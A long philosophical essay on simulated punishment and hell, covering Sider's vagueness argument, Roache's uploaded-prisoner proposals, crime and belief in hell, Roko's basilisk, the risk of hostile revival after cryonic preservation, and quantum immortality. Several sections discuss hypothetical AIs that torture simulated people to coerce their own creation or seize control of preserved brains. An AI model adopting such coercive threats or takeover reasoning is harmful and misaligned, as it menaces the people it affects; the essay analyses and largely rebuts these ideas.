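Some survey participants said that 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, which is about 80 million of the people now alive. The 80-millionth worst person would suffer this punishment and the next worst would escape it, although their actions would hardly differ.

Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, argues against any afterlife that sends everyone to either heaven or hell. Justice requires judges to treat very similar people in similar ways. Suppose that God judged people by how many obscenities they had uttered. There would be a number N such that a person who had uttered N obscenities went to hell and a person who had uttered N − 1 went to heaven. No just God would treat them so differently over one swear word. The same problem arises if God judges people by their donations to charity, their kind acts or any mixture of these.

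Sider argues that faith has borderline cases too, such as a drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday, or a child who professes belief at ten without quite knowing what it means. He is answering Christians, who often say that God judges people by their faith and that a person either has faith or lacks it.

A more powerful objection comes from one of Jesus's parables, in which a landowner gives a full day's wage to workers who arrived an hour before sunset. Those who worked all day complain, and he answers that he has the right to be generous with his own money. Likewise, perhaps everyone deserves hell and God generously spares some. Sider replies that a landowner has limited money to give away. It is also much harder to defend rescuing one person from agony on a whim while leaving a nearly identical person in it.

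A human builder could avoid the sharp line by making sentences slightly longer for slightly worse people. Sider finds a graded afterlife more defensible than the usual kind, though Joaquin (2019) warns in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both* that giving up the two-way division may lead to a new version of the puzzle. A graded system also has no obvious place for an eternal sentence. Any finite sentence is far shorter than an endless one, so two similar people on either side of that gap would be treated very differently, unless the endless punishment were so mild that it barely mattered.

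### A thousand years in nine hours

In 2013 a British court gave life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, to the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, tortured and murdered. The philosopher Rebecca Roache wrote in *Enhanced punishment* that this seemed "almost laughably inadequate", and listed technologies that could make such sentences harsher. Doctors might extend prisoners' lives so that they could serve for centuries. Prisons might slow down their inmates' sense of time. Robots might replace human guards, who have to keep prisoners fairly content so that the guards themselves stay safe. Or the state might upload a criminal's mind and run it a million times faster than normal.

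At that speed, the uploaded criminal would serve a thousand years in about 8.8 hours and a 30-year sentence in 16 minutes. Roache pointed out that this would be much cheaper than keeping someone alive in prison for a millennium. But the speed would also make mistakes almost impossible to correct. If the court learned a day later that it had convicted the wrong man, he could already have served more than 2,700 years. If an appeal took a year, he could have served a million years by the time it ended.

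Roache's ideas reached a wider public in 2014 through an interview in Aeon magazine. Corrections1, a trade publication for prison staff, reported that people might soon be able to create an "artificial hell". A hostile writer in The New Atlantis thought her rhetoric would excite a gulag warden. Roache replied in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these punishments and wanted philosophers to examine them before anyone used them. She accepted that her original post had been unusually emotional.

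She still thought retributivists had a problem. If punishments must match crimes and must also be humane, no permitted punishment can match the torture of a child. David Wallace had already given the best reply in a comment on her first post. Whips, racks and starvation diets would match the crime without any new technology, and Britain doesn't use them, on the principle that the state should not inflict such suffering even on people who have inflicted it themselves. Anyone who accepts this principle has given up the idea that a punishment must hurt as much as the crime.

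In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* (Practical Ethics), Luke Davies objected that a drug that sped up a prisoner's mind would leave him alone with his thoughts, because nothing around him could keep up. Davies considered this psychological torture, though he admitted having no principle for telling torture from severe but fair punishment. Anders Sandberg, who was working with Roache on a paper about these questions, commented that retribution was a less plausible aim than rehabilitating criminals or keeping them away from the public, and that extra suffering served neither of those two aims.

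A longer sentence may not be harsher. Roache observed that many American prisoners on death row ask for life imprisonment instead. Keeping a murderer alive for 300 years might benefit him, unless the state also made those years miserable.

### Does a copy inherit the guilt?

Roache doubted that uploading would ever be practical as a punishment, because nobody could be sure that the upload was the criminal. Suppose a man murdered his neighbour and died without being caught, and technicians preserved his brain. On a psychological view of survival, an emulation made from the brain is the murderer and may be as guilty as he was, but on the brain-continuity view it is a new person who remembers another man's crime.

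Augustine believed that babies are born guilty of Adam's sin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all retributivists outside his tradition find inherited guilt absurd. If an emulation of a murderer is a different person from the murderer, he is in the same position as the baby, since he didn't choose the brain he was copied from. The emulation may still be dangerous, which would be a reason to supervise him but not to torment him.

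Having a murderer's character isn't enough for guilt either. If the technicians had scanned the man the day before the murder, the emulation might have the same temper and the same grudge against his neighbour, but would not have killed anyone.

A proportionate sentence is hard to define when the offender can be copied. If a murder deserves 20 years and the operator runs two perfect emulations of the murderer, making each serve the full sentence adds up to 40 years for one murder. If the sentence can be divided between copies instead, the operator could make a million of them, have each serve ten and a half minutes, and claim that justice had been done.

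Very long sentences also change the prisoner. Parfit thought a convict deserves less punishment if he has become less closely connected to the person who committed the crime. If half of those connections disappeared every century, about a thousandth would remain after 1,000 years. The operator could prevent this by freezing the prisoner's character, but then the prisoner could never repent.

Reconstruction is much worse. If ten facts about the man are unknown, as in the 40-bit example, an operator who picks one of the 1,024 candidates at random has a 99.9 percent chance of punishing somebody who did nothing. If he punishes all of them to be sure of punishing the murderer, he torments at least 1,023 innocent people. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Some of the unknown facts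 might also affect how guilty the real man was, such as whether somebody had threatened his children.

A resurrection simulation doesn't solve the problem. If the simulated man put down the knife at the last moment, the AI would have to correct him, and he would then kill because the operator made him. If the simulated neighbour was conscious, the operator would also have arranged a second murder to punish the first.

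### Would a hell deter anyone?

The builder may stop arguing that people deserve hell and argue instead that it would make the living behave better, as the Pavulean politician in *Surface Detail* believes. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, compared official crime figures from 67 countries with surveys of 143,197 people. Countries with more belief in hell had less crime than countries with equal belief in heaven, while those with more belief in heaven had more crime than countries with equal belief in hell. Both results held after controlling for national income, inequality, imprisonment and several other factors.

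The estimated effects of belief in hell and belief in heaven nearly cancel out. A country one standard deviation above average in belief in hell would have a crime rate 1.94 standard deviations lower, but being equally far above average in belief in heaven would raise it by 1.96. Shariff said in *Belief in hell, according to international data, is associated with reduced crime* (2012) that overall religious belief showed "no hint of a relationship" with crime. The study therefore suggests that crime is lower where nearly everyone who believes in heaven also believes in hell, not that religious countries are safer.

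The correlation doesn't prove that fear of hell prevents crime either. Something else may affect both beliefs and crime, or crime may affect what people believe. National figures also can't show whether the believers are the ones who obey the law. In the mainly Muslim countries of Asia, nearly everyone believed in both heaven and hell, so there was too little variation to find a pattern. Shariff and Rhemtulla do cite experiments that are consistent with the correlation. In one, Christians who had just written about God's forgiveness overpaid themselves by nearly two dollars in a later task, while the other groups overpaid themselves by less than 50 cents. But people who wrote about God's punishments were no more honest than the control group, which already took so little that there was hardly any room to improve.

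Belief in hell may reduce crime, but *The Emotional Toll of Hell* reports that people who believe in hell are less happy and less satisfied with their lives, and that reminding people of hell seems to lower their mood.

Any deterrence in these surveys came from what people believed about hell, so it doesn't depend on whether hell exists. Aquinas wrote that punishments can correct people "not only when they are being inflicted, but also when they are decreed". He still thought God would carry out the threat, but a government that cared only about deterrence would not need to.

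The builder could argue that people will fear a hell more if they can watch it. But he could broadcast mindless characters instead, and viewers wouldn't know the difference. If somebody exposed the fraud, people might stop believing the government's threats, but that would be much less harmful than torturing people for ever. A secret hell would deter nobody, and a hell built in 2300 can't deter someone who died in 1950.

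Harsher punishment may not deter much. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the severity of the sentence. Endless torment can also remove a criminal's reason to hold back, since a kidnapper who already faces hell for kidnapping has nothing more to lose by killing his victim.

### Roko's basilisk

A man who died in 1950 might have behaved differently if he had predicted a simulated hell in 2300. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument based on this idea on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. The argument concerned a future superintelligent AI that wants to do as much good as possible. People die every day because it hasn't been built yet, so it would want its makers to have worked faster. It might therefore torture simulations of everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it.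 Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to help.

People named the argument Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its gaze, because the threat applies only to those who have thought of it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made the argument famous. He later said that he hadn't believed the argument but had worried that somebody might find a version that worked.

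The simplest objection is that the AI couldn't torture anyone until it had been built, and by then torture couldn't make that happen any sooner. According to causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the best effects, so the AI wouldn't use electricity on torture that achieved nothing.

Roko's argument therefore needs another theory of rational choice. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory tells you to take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is already inside them. But people who take both usually get $1,000, while people who take only the closed box usually get $1 million.

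Under evidential decision theory, you should do whatever would be the best news about the world, which means taking only the closed box. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, you should also take only the closed box, but because you should choose as if you were fixing the result of a calculation that the predictor has also run. An AI that reasoned this way might carry out a threat at a loss to itself, because people in the past had predicted its policy and acted on the prediction.

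Evidential decision theory doesn't support the basilisk. The AI would already know when it was built and who had helped, so torturing people would give it no new evidence about either. Functional decision theory could support the threat, but only if people's predictions depend on what the AI really decides. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition because it knows you extremely well, whereas a frightened reader in 2010 couldn't work out what a superintelligence would do. He would have imagined the same cruel machine whatever the real AI later decided, so the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

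The threat also fails against people who ignore it. Suppose the AI gains 100 units from each person who helps it and loses 1 unit for each simulation it tortures. If it threatens 1,000 people and 20 give in, it gains 2,000 units and loses 980 by torturing simulations of the rest. If only five give in, it gains 500 and loses 995. Threatening everyone benefits the AI only if at least about one person in a hundred gives in.

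An AI that could reconstruct someone well enough to torture him could probably also work out whether he would have given in to the threat of torture. If he would have ignored the threat, the AI would gain nothing by making it and would use up resources by carrying it out, so its best policy is to leave him alone. If he would have given in, he would have helped the AI, and it would have no reason to punish him. A well-informed AI following this policy would therefore never torture anybody. A badly informed one might still threaten everybody if enough people gave in, so anyone who gives in gives such an AI more reason to threaten others.

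People tempted to give in would also have to decide which AI to obey. A rival AI might torture everyone who had helped to build Roko's, and there is no more reason to expect Roko's AI than the rival.

The basilisk would be a real danger if frightened people built an AI to torture those who hadn't helped create it. The AI might then carry out the threat because they had programmed it to, even if it gained nothing.

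## Should fear of a hostile revival stop people from being preserved?

Ruth is 70, and her life insurance would pay for Alcor to preserve her when she dies. She has read about simulated hells and wonders whether cremation would be safer.

Cryonicists have usually told people like Ruth that they have nothing to lose. Robert Ettinger wrote in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", because at worst frozen people stay dead, and at best they live again. According to Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, this argument still circulates widely among cryonicists. It treats preservation as what game theorists call a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

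Story, a philosopher, objects that revival could put Ruth in a trap, where her life would never again be worth living and she would have no way to end it. A prisoner whose captors are slowly torturing him to death is often in this position. Ettinger thought that people who disliked the future could kill themselves or be frozen again, but someone in a trap can do neither. Ruth therefore has to decide whether preservation is a good gamble.

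### A simple bet

Suppose preservation gives Ruth a 5 percent chance of revival, and 1 percent of revivals are hostile. Her chance of a good revival is 4.95 percent, and her chance of a hostile one is 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Let G be how much better a good revival is than staying dead, and B how much worse a hostile one is. Leaving costs aside, she should sign up if

0.05 × 0.99 × G > 0.05 × 0.01 × B

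The 0.05 cancels, which leaves B < 99G, so Ruth should sign up unless the hostile revival is more than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. The same would hold if her chance of revival were one in a million, though she might then decide that signing up wasn't worth Alcor's fee.

| Share of revivals that are hostile | Ruth should refuse if B is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × G |
| 10% | 9 × G |
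| 1% | 99 × G |
| 0.1% | 999 × G |

Both lives could be extremely long. Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, imagined a technology company that runs uploaded people at 1,000 times normal speed and won't let them die because they are profitable. If the company keeps its virtual world going for 50 years, a depressed resident endures 50,000 years of misery. In the 2024 paper, Story raised the speed to 10,000 times normal, which extends the misery to 500,000 years.

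Suppose a good revival would give Ruth 1,000 happy years, and a miserable year is as bad as a happy year is good. The slower world is then 50 times as bad as the good revival is good, so she should sign up. For the faster world the ratio is 500, so she should refuse unless fewer than one revival in 501 turns out that way. Her decision therefore depends uncomfortably on an invented processor speed. But a kind operator could run her faster too, and if both lives lasted 500,000 years, the ratio would fall to one.

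Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that a small chance of anti-ageing treatments and uploading could make the far future the main influence on a person's expected well-being. That applies to bad futures as well as good ones. David Shaw has called the possible benefits of cryonics "virtually infinite", but if the possible harm is infinite too, the sum of the two has no definite value. Story compares this to a standard objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because heaven is worth any sacrifice. The objection is that believing for selfish reasons might be what sends someone to hell.

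### If suffering counts for more

Ruth may think agony matters more than an equal amount of happiness. If she gives agony ten times the weight, a hostile revival that was 20 times as bad as the good one was good counts as 200 times as bad. With a 1 percent hostile share, she should change her mind and refuse preservation.

On the strictest view, no amount of happiness can make up for unbearable suffering. G then doesn't matter, and Ruth should refuse preservation if it adds any chance of a hostile revival, however small. But staying alive also carries some risk of unbearable pain, from a fire or a cancer, so the same view seems to imply that she should die today. If she would rather live ten more years, she already accepts some risk of agony in exchange for ordinary happiness. She could still consistently refuse preservation, because the agony of a hostile revival may never end, unlike the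 pain of a fire or a cancer.

Story also argues that living in the distant future would probably be a transformative experience, one that changes what a person wants and that she can't properly imagine beforehand. Someone in 400 BC could not have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for him. Ruth therefore can't be sure how large G is. She can be more confident about B, because torture would be bad for her whatever she came to want. This gives her some reason for caution. She might also sign up out of curiosity, which Story accepts as a rational motive and a common one among cryonicists.

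### Who would take the trouble?

The main reason for optimism is that reviving a stranger is a lot of work, and people who take that much trouble over a patient probably wish her well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) entry on cryonics raises the possibility that future people won't care about reviving strangers. Their indifference would lower Ruth's chance of revival, but she would simply stay dead, as she would have without preservation. Many disasters would have the same result, such as a war that stopped deliveries of liquid nitrogen. In the forum debate *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one commenter expected an indifferent AI to clear away the stored brains to make room for its own processors, without reviving anybody.

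The decision depends on how keen cruel people would be to revive someone, compared with kind people. Suppose that kind people control the tanks in 30 percent of futures and revive Ruth in half of those, while cruel people control them in 10 percent and revive her in 1 percent of those. Her chance of a good revival is 15 percent and of a hostile one 0.1 percent, so she should sign up unless the harm of a hostile revival (B) is more than 150 times the benefit of a good one (G). If the cruel people would instead revive her a quarter of the time, her chance of a hostile revival rises to 2.5 percent, and she should refuse if B is more than six times G.

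Some people would have reasons to revive Ruth that have nothing to do with her welfare. Fanatics might want to punish her for something her own century allowed, such as eating meat. Story suggests that researchers might treat a rare survivor of the twenty-first century as a specimen too valuable to let die. Forum commenters point out that doctors have to try revival on somebody first. They also imagine a future in which anyone can download scans of preserved brains, children practise programming on them, and web companies make them read every page on the internet. If each copy is a continuation of Ruth, the harm from one leaked scan could be many times greater than the benefit of a good revival.

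Another commenter asked why anyone would force reluctant old minds to work when they could make new ones that didn't object. This is a good reason to doubt that exploiters would revive Ruth for ordinary labour, at least once they can make new minds. It is a weaker reason to doubt that historians would revive her, because they need someone who really lived in her time.

Ruth could also end up trapped without anyone wishing her harm. Kind doctors might revive her with severe dementia and keep her alive for centuries. Story adds that a virtual world might forbid suicide for good reasons, and that the rule might suit everyone except a few unhappy people from the past. In *Survey what's the most negative plausible cryonics works*, one contributor describes a mix of accident and malice, in which a patient wakes with many of her memories missing and trusts a stranger who scams her by claiming to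 have been her close friend. Ruth should include all these cases in the hostile 1 percent, which makes that figure look low.

Cryonicists reply that the living face the same dangers. In *annabelle's shortform*, annabelle asked whether a hostile superintelligence might revive cryonics patients for its own purposes. A commenter who had signed up with Alcor answered that intact living brains would be easier for it to use than damaged frozen ones. That answer is reasonable if the AI takes over while Ruth is alive, but if it takes over in 2150, her brain may still exist only because it was preserved.

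The same commenter agreed that frozen people are less able to respond to danger, since a living person who saw a hostile AI coming could choose to die first. But he doubted that many would get the chance, because an AI that wanted their minds would be foolish to announce it.

Story thinks nobody can yet estimate how likely a trap is, which seems right. The uncertainty matters because the advice would be very different if 10 percent of revivals were hostile than if 0.1 percent were.

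### Would benevolent AIs outnumber hostile ones?

Turchin argues that benevolent AIs could revive so many people that hostile revivals would be astronomically rare by comparison. They could also rescue a captive by making many copies of her next moment of experience, in which the pain has stopped. If he is right, Ruth has little reason to fear a hostile revival.

Turchin's argument requires hostile AIs to be very rare. He expects them to come from unlikely mistakes, such as a programmer putting a minus sign where a benevolent AI's goals needed a plus. Most other failed AIs would kill people without tormenting them. But a fanatic could also build a hostile AI on purpose, and it is much harder to say how rare that would be.

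Turchin's evidence is that most people today aren't in torment. If 99 percent of all minds were in hell, Ruth would have only a 1 percent chance of an ordinary life, so hostile AIs probably don't dominate the universe. But if 1 percent of minds were in hell, she would still have a 99 percent chance of an ordinary life, so she can't tell from her experience whether the share is 1 percent or one in a million. She also needs to know the share among revived people, which could be much higher than the share among everyone who ever lives.

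The rescue also requires that other universes contain benevolent AIs, and that a copy of Ruth made there would be Ruth herself. If only one universe exists and a hostile AI controls it, there are no benevolent AIs to outnumber it. Turchin admits that a hostile AI might still keep one randomly chosen victim by spending an entire universe's resources on her, and that the benevolent AIs might lose.

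In the comments on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, one participant hoped that hostile AIs would be less common if they knew they would lose and be punished. A critic replied that hostile AIs could have too many different goals for any general deterrent to work.

Turchin thinks a sufferer could reasonably give the rescue a 10 to 50 percent chance of working. Even at 50 percent, it would only cut Ruth's hostile share from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. She should still refuse if B is more than 199 times G, a threshold higher than the 99 times without the rescue but far short of astronomical safety.

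### How much would refusing protect her?

Story assumes that a person who dies without preservation can't end up in a trap. But Ruth has sent thousands of emails, and someone might try to reconstruct her from them. Suppose that after cremation she would have a 0.5 percent chance of a good reconstruction and a 0.02 percent chance of a hostile one. Preservation then adds 4.45 percentage points to her chance of a good revival and only 0.03 points to her chance of a hostile one. She should sign up unless B is more than about 148 times G, rather than 99 times.

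Refusing preservation would raise the hostile share of her possible revivals from 1 percent to almost 4 percent, which is the effect Turchin warns about. But her overall chance of a hostile revival would fall from one in 2,000 to one in 5,000.

Reconstruction threatens Ruth only if the reconstructed woman would be her. Turchin accepts that if a copy of a person is somebody else, hostile resurrection is impossible and death is a safe escape. On the brain-continuity view, cremation would protect Ruth completely. If she chose preservation instead, a captor could trap her only by repairing her brain, because scanning it would produce somebody else.

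Ruth's refusal to be preserved would do little to protect anyone else, because a captor who wanted a million prisoners could copy another patient or create new people. Her fear of a hostile revival is therefore mainly a reason to protect herself, and people who weigh suffering differently may reasonably choose differently. This is a problem for government-mandated cryonics for everyone, one of the policies considered in *Cryonics for all?* (Thau, 2020). Thau counts a longer life as a benefit only if the added part is worth living, and a mandate would force people to risk that it isn't.

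### What Ruth could ask for

The commenter who had signed up with Alcor says that members normally leave instructions about revival, such as whether they would accept uploading and how good the technology must be first. Ruth could ask not to be among the first 100 patients revived, and to wait until earlier patients have lived well for ten years and been free to leave. Such instructions would protect her from experiments and honest mistakes, but a captor would ignore them.

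To stop a captor from reviving a preserved patient, somebody would have to destroy her brain before he reached it. The forum debate began with a proposal for an "out-clause", an instruction for the cryonics organisation to end a patient's preservation if certain warning signs appear, such as a dictator's army about to take over. Commenters found many ways this could fail. The staff might misread the instructions, or use vague wording as an excuse for corruption. A new law might forbid them to act, or a hostile AI might take over before they could. After thousands of years, perhaps nobody would understand the language the instructions were written in.

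The clause could also destroy Ruth when she would have been fine. One commenter imagined a nuclear war after which everybody is telekinetic, and asked how anyone could leave sensible instructions for a future like that. Another advised patients to choose deferment instead of death and wait for bad times to pass. Waiting would preserve her chance of a good revival but would also leave her brain where a captor could find it.

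Suppose the clause would prevent half of the hostile revivals, but false alarms would also prevent a fifth of the good ones. In the original example, Ruth's chance of a good revival falls from 4.95 to 3.96 percent, and her chance of a hostile one from 0.05 to 0.025 percent. If B is less than about 40 times G, she should sign up without the clause. If B is between about 40 and 158 times G, she should sign up with it, and above that she should choose cremation. So fear of a hostile revival can justify adding the clause even when it doesn't justify refusing preservation.

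Ruth could also delete her emails and photographs, but this would protect her very little if she left her whole brain in a tank. It would also deprive a kind operator of records to check the revival against. Turchin thinks deleting data is useless if a hostile AI generates every possible person, and recommends helping to create a benevolent AI instead. Refusing preservation wouldn't protect Ruth from that hostile AI either.

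Someone also has to act on any out-clause. The commenter with the Alcor contract said that cryonics companies "are not enormously competent" and that he wouldn't trust one to destroy his brain on request. He would want a personal promise from an employee he knew well and trusted. But an employee who is 40 now will probably die long before anyone can revive Ruth, so that employee would have to find a successor willing to make the same promise.

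## Do quantum mechanics or an infinite universe make death impossible, and survival terrible?

Ruth assumes that if she chooses cremation and nobody reconstructs her, she will have no more experiences. Some physicists and philosophers have argued instead that some version of her will survive whatever happens, and that she should expect to be that version. If so, she can't escape a bad future by dying. Even without a cruel operator, she may also have to fear growing sicker and sicker without ever dying.

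### Branches and their measure

Quantum mechanics assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each thing a particle might do. Suppose a physicist is about to measure an electron's spin, which can be up or down, with amplitudes of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. By the Born rule, the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so she has a 36 percent chance of seeing up and a 64 percent chance of seeing down. Many experiments have confirmed this rule.

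The Schrödinger equation, which governs amplitudes, never reduces the two results to one. Textbooks often add a separate process, called collapse, in which a measurement makes one result real and the other disappear. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed doing without collapse. In his account, when the physicist looks at her detector, one version of her sees up and another sees down. The two versions can't affect each other afterwards, so each seems to live in a world where only one result occurred. This is the many-worlds interpretation, and the worlds are called branches.

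There are two branches here, but the result is up only 36 percent of the time, so a physicist who kept betting on up at even odds would lose money in the long run. Supporters therefore give each branch a measure, or weight, equal to its squared amplitude. If the down branch, with a measure of 0.64, later splits into two equal branches, each has a measure of 0.32, so the total stays the same.

Critics doubt that supporters can justify these weights. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no derivation of the Born rule from the many-worlds interpretation can succeed. David Lewis rejected the interpretation largely because of its trouble with probability. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau (2004) replied that it explains probability better than the orthodox view does. If the interpretation is false, the quantum argument for immortality fails.

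### Ten flips of a quantum coin

In 1935 Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a box with a device that kills it if a radioactive atom decays. If Everett was right, the cat lives in one branch and dies in another. The argument for quantum immortality considers what the cat should expect:

1. Every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch.
2. So if a quantum event decides whether the cat dies, it survives in some branch.
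3. Nobody experiences being dead.
4. So any experience the cat has afterwards will be an experience of having survived.
5. So the cat should expect to survive.
6. Every cause of death depends on quantum events that might have gone differently, so the same reasoning applies to every danger, and the cat should expect to live for ever.

Suppose the device runs ten times, with a 50 percent chance of killing the cat each time. If there is one world, the cat has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, but if there are many, a cat certainly survives in a branch that holds 1/1,024 of the original measure. People who open the box will almost always find a dead cat, while a surviving cat will remember ten harmless clicks.

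Wilson (2020), in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*, explains why some people regard this experiment as a private test of the many-worlds interpretation. If there is only one world, the chance of being dead after m runs is 1 − (1/2)^m, which quickly approaches 1. An observer who survived a great many runs might therefore conclude that there are many worlds, but nobody outside the box would share her evidence. The argument also requires death to be certain and too quick for her to experience.

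According to *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009), Everett believed in quantum immortality, possibly as early as 1957, but didn't publicise it. Everett's biographer Peter Byrne thought he probably didn't hold this view. The physicist Euan Squires mentioned the thought experiment in a 1986 book, and Hans Moravec published a version soon afterwards. The cosmologist Max Tegmark made it famous in the late 1990s.

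### The terrifying corollary

David Lewis gave a lecture on the subject in June 2001, a few months before he died, and it was published in 2004. According to the University of Manchester's summary, he reasoned that Schrödinger's cat should ignore the branches in which it dies, because it cannot expect to experience being dead. Lewis thought the same would apply to us if the wave function never collapsed, and he called this a "terrifying corollary".

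Most deaths are neither certain nor swift. There are many states of injury and illness between perfect health and death, and a person in serious danger is much more likely to end up in one of them than to escape unharmed. Suppose each crisis in a person's life leaves 1 percent of their measure unharmed, 9 percent maimed and 90 percent dead. Nine out of ten survivors are then maimed, and the survivors go on to face the next crisis.

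| Crises so far | Measure still alive | Survivors never maimed | Average number of maimings per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 9 |

Someone who ignores the branches in which she is dead should therefore expect to survive in ever worse condition. The table overstates how fast this happens because it uses the same odds for everyone in every crisis, while someone already badly hurt is more likely to die of the next injury. Taking this into account, harm still accumulates, but more slowly. If a maimed person had a 1 percent chance of surviving another crisis instead of 10 percent, about 43 percent of those alive after two crises would be maimed twice, compared with 81 percent in the original example.

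Furcas (2012) started an online discussion with the question *If MWI is correct, should we expect to experience Quantum Torment?* A commenter asked why agony should last longer than pleasure, since a man enjoying a hot shower also has a branch in which the shower goes on and on. Furcas answered that the man will have a next experience whether or not he stays in the shower, but a dying patient will have one only if she survives, and she will probably still be suffering.

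According to Papineau's *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Lewis saw the corollary as a reason to wish the many-worlds interpretation were false, but not as a reason to believe it was.

### How much could the survivors suffer?

In *Should we fear quantum torment?* (2012), the philosopher István Aranyosi accepted the argument for immortality but tried to show that survival need not be horrific. People usually lose consciousness before they die, and the argument implies only that a person will go on having experiences. Aranyosi therefore thought that the important split comes just before she would pass out, not just before she would die. On this view, someone who steps in front of a car should expect it to miss her or hit her only lightly.

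Aranyosi also noted that severe brain damage reduces a person's ability to suffer, so a mind that barely exists can't be in great agony. Patients who come out of a coma often remember nothing of it. In the worst case, he thought, such a patient might have one very brief moment of awareness, possibly a painful one, instead of an eternity of pain.

These facts are reassuring about head injuries and comas, but less so about cancer, paralysis and depression, which Turchin points out can last for years without dulling consciousness. A patient with locked-in syndrome may be fully alert but able to move only her eyes.

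The point about losing consciousness also implies that nobody should expect to fall asleep. A commenter on the Furcas thread gave the example of Bob, who has a 50 percent chance of falling asleep for the next eight hours. Bob can't experience being asleep, but it would be silly for him to conclude that he is certain to be awake in two hours. A believer can answer that the sleeping Bob will wake up later, so his branch still counts. But then the branch where the accident victim passes out and wakes up in hospital without her legs also counts, as do the branches of most of the other maimed survivors.

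### Measure falls with every death

Mallah, a physicist who finds the many-worlds interpretation plausible, thinks that the whole argument confuses measure with probability. He takes measure to be the amount of consciousness in a branch, and defines the "effective probability" of an outcome as

(measure of seeing that outcome) / (total measure)

Normally the total measure stays the same, so measure and effective probability rise and fall together and nobody has to distinguish them. When a cat dies in half of the measure, the total falls too. After one run of the device, the surviving cats have a measure of 0.5 out of a total of 0.5, so the effective probability of having survived is 1. After ten runs the effective probability is still 1, but the measure is 1/1,024. Mallah says that, for the cat's purposes, this is no different from an ordinary 1 in 1,024 chance of survival.

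He supports this by imagining a slower device that takes several minutes to kill. During those minutes there are healthy cats and dying cats, and switching on the device was plainly bad for the dying ones. When they die, the healthy cats gain nothing, because consciousness doesn't jump from one branch to another. A faster device would leave exactly the same healthy cats, so its speed can't make it harmless. It would spare the cat the experience of dying, but the cat would still lose the life it would have had in the other half of the measure.

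Mallah also argues that if we were immortal, we should expect to find ourselves very old. If a woman lived for 80 ordinary years and then for a million more, a randomly chosen moment of her life would have only about a 0.008 percent chance of falling in the first 80 years. Finding that she is 45 is therefore strong evidence that she won't live the extra million. But if she survives beyond 80 only in branches whose total measure halves every year, the later years add less than two full years of measure, so about 98 percent of her life by measure falls before she turns 80. On this view, she should expect to find herself at an age like 45, even though some version of her lives to 1,000.

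A believer can object that everyone has to live through the first 80 years, and that an immortal who reasoned this way at 45 would be wrong. Mallah accepts this but replies that the immortal would get the right answer at nearly every moment of their life. His argument depends on treating one's present moment as a random sample from one's whole life, and philosophers disagree about when that is allowed. The argument is still awkward for believers, because they have to explain why none of them is older than everyone else alive.

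In a comment that Mallah quotes, Tegmark agreed that he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet" if the argument had no flaw. He thought its flaw was treating dying as an abrupt change from alive to dead. As his brain cells gave out, he would probably become less and less aware until his death was an anticlimax. He therefore thought the reasoning applied to the quantum device, which kills abruptly, but not to old age.

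Lewis and Tegmark both started from the fact that people die by degrees but reached opposite conclusions. Lewis expected always to be left just short of death. Tegmark expected his awareness to fade smoothly to nothing, with no single moment at which he had to either survive or stop. Mallah rejected Tegmark's argument. A branch where Tegmark fades has no effect on branches where he is still wide awake, so it can't prevent him from being immortal there. In Mallah's view, Tegmark isn't immortal because the wide-awake branches have less and less measure.

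### Whether to leave out the branches without you

Even when believers and critics agree about all the physics, they disagree about whether someone deciding what to expect should first assume she will be alive.

The philosopher Peter Lewis illustrated this by imagining that somebody invites you to get into the box with Schrödinger's cat for an hour, with a 50 percent chance of death. If you refuse, you may receive a nonlethal punishment. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 100 to you, a punished life 60 and death 0, and that half of those who refuse are punished. Refusing is then worth 80 on average. Getting in is worth 100 if you average only over your living successors, but 50 if you average over all the branches.

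Papineau could find no good reason to count only the living successors. Even if only experiences have value, so that a branch without you is neither good nor bad, that branch is still worse than one in which you have good experiences, and that comparison is enough to make the decision. If the absence of experiences were a reason to ignore the branches where you die, it would also be a reason to ignore death if there were only one world.

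The other mistake, which Papineau calls "premature renormalization", is to think you should be certain of surviving because your surviving successor can be certain of it after the hour. Beforehand, the branches in which you die are still half of your future. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain that she has won, but she would have been foolish to spend the money the day before. Papineau allows an exception for the minority of versions of quantum theory in which branches exist only where there are minds to experience them, since there would then be no branch in which you are dead.

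O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, defends believers in quantum immortality, whom he calls immortalists. He says they are asking "Where will I find myself?", which is only about branches that contain you. The Born rule still applies in the usual way to "What will happen?", which is about every branch. He compares the immortalists' question to asking what kind of home you could give a child if you had one. Futures in which you never have a child are irrelevant to that question, and leaving them out doesn't break any law of probability.

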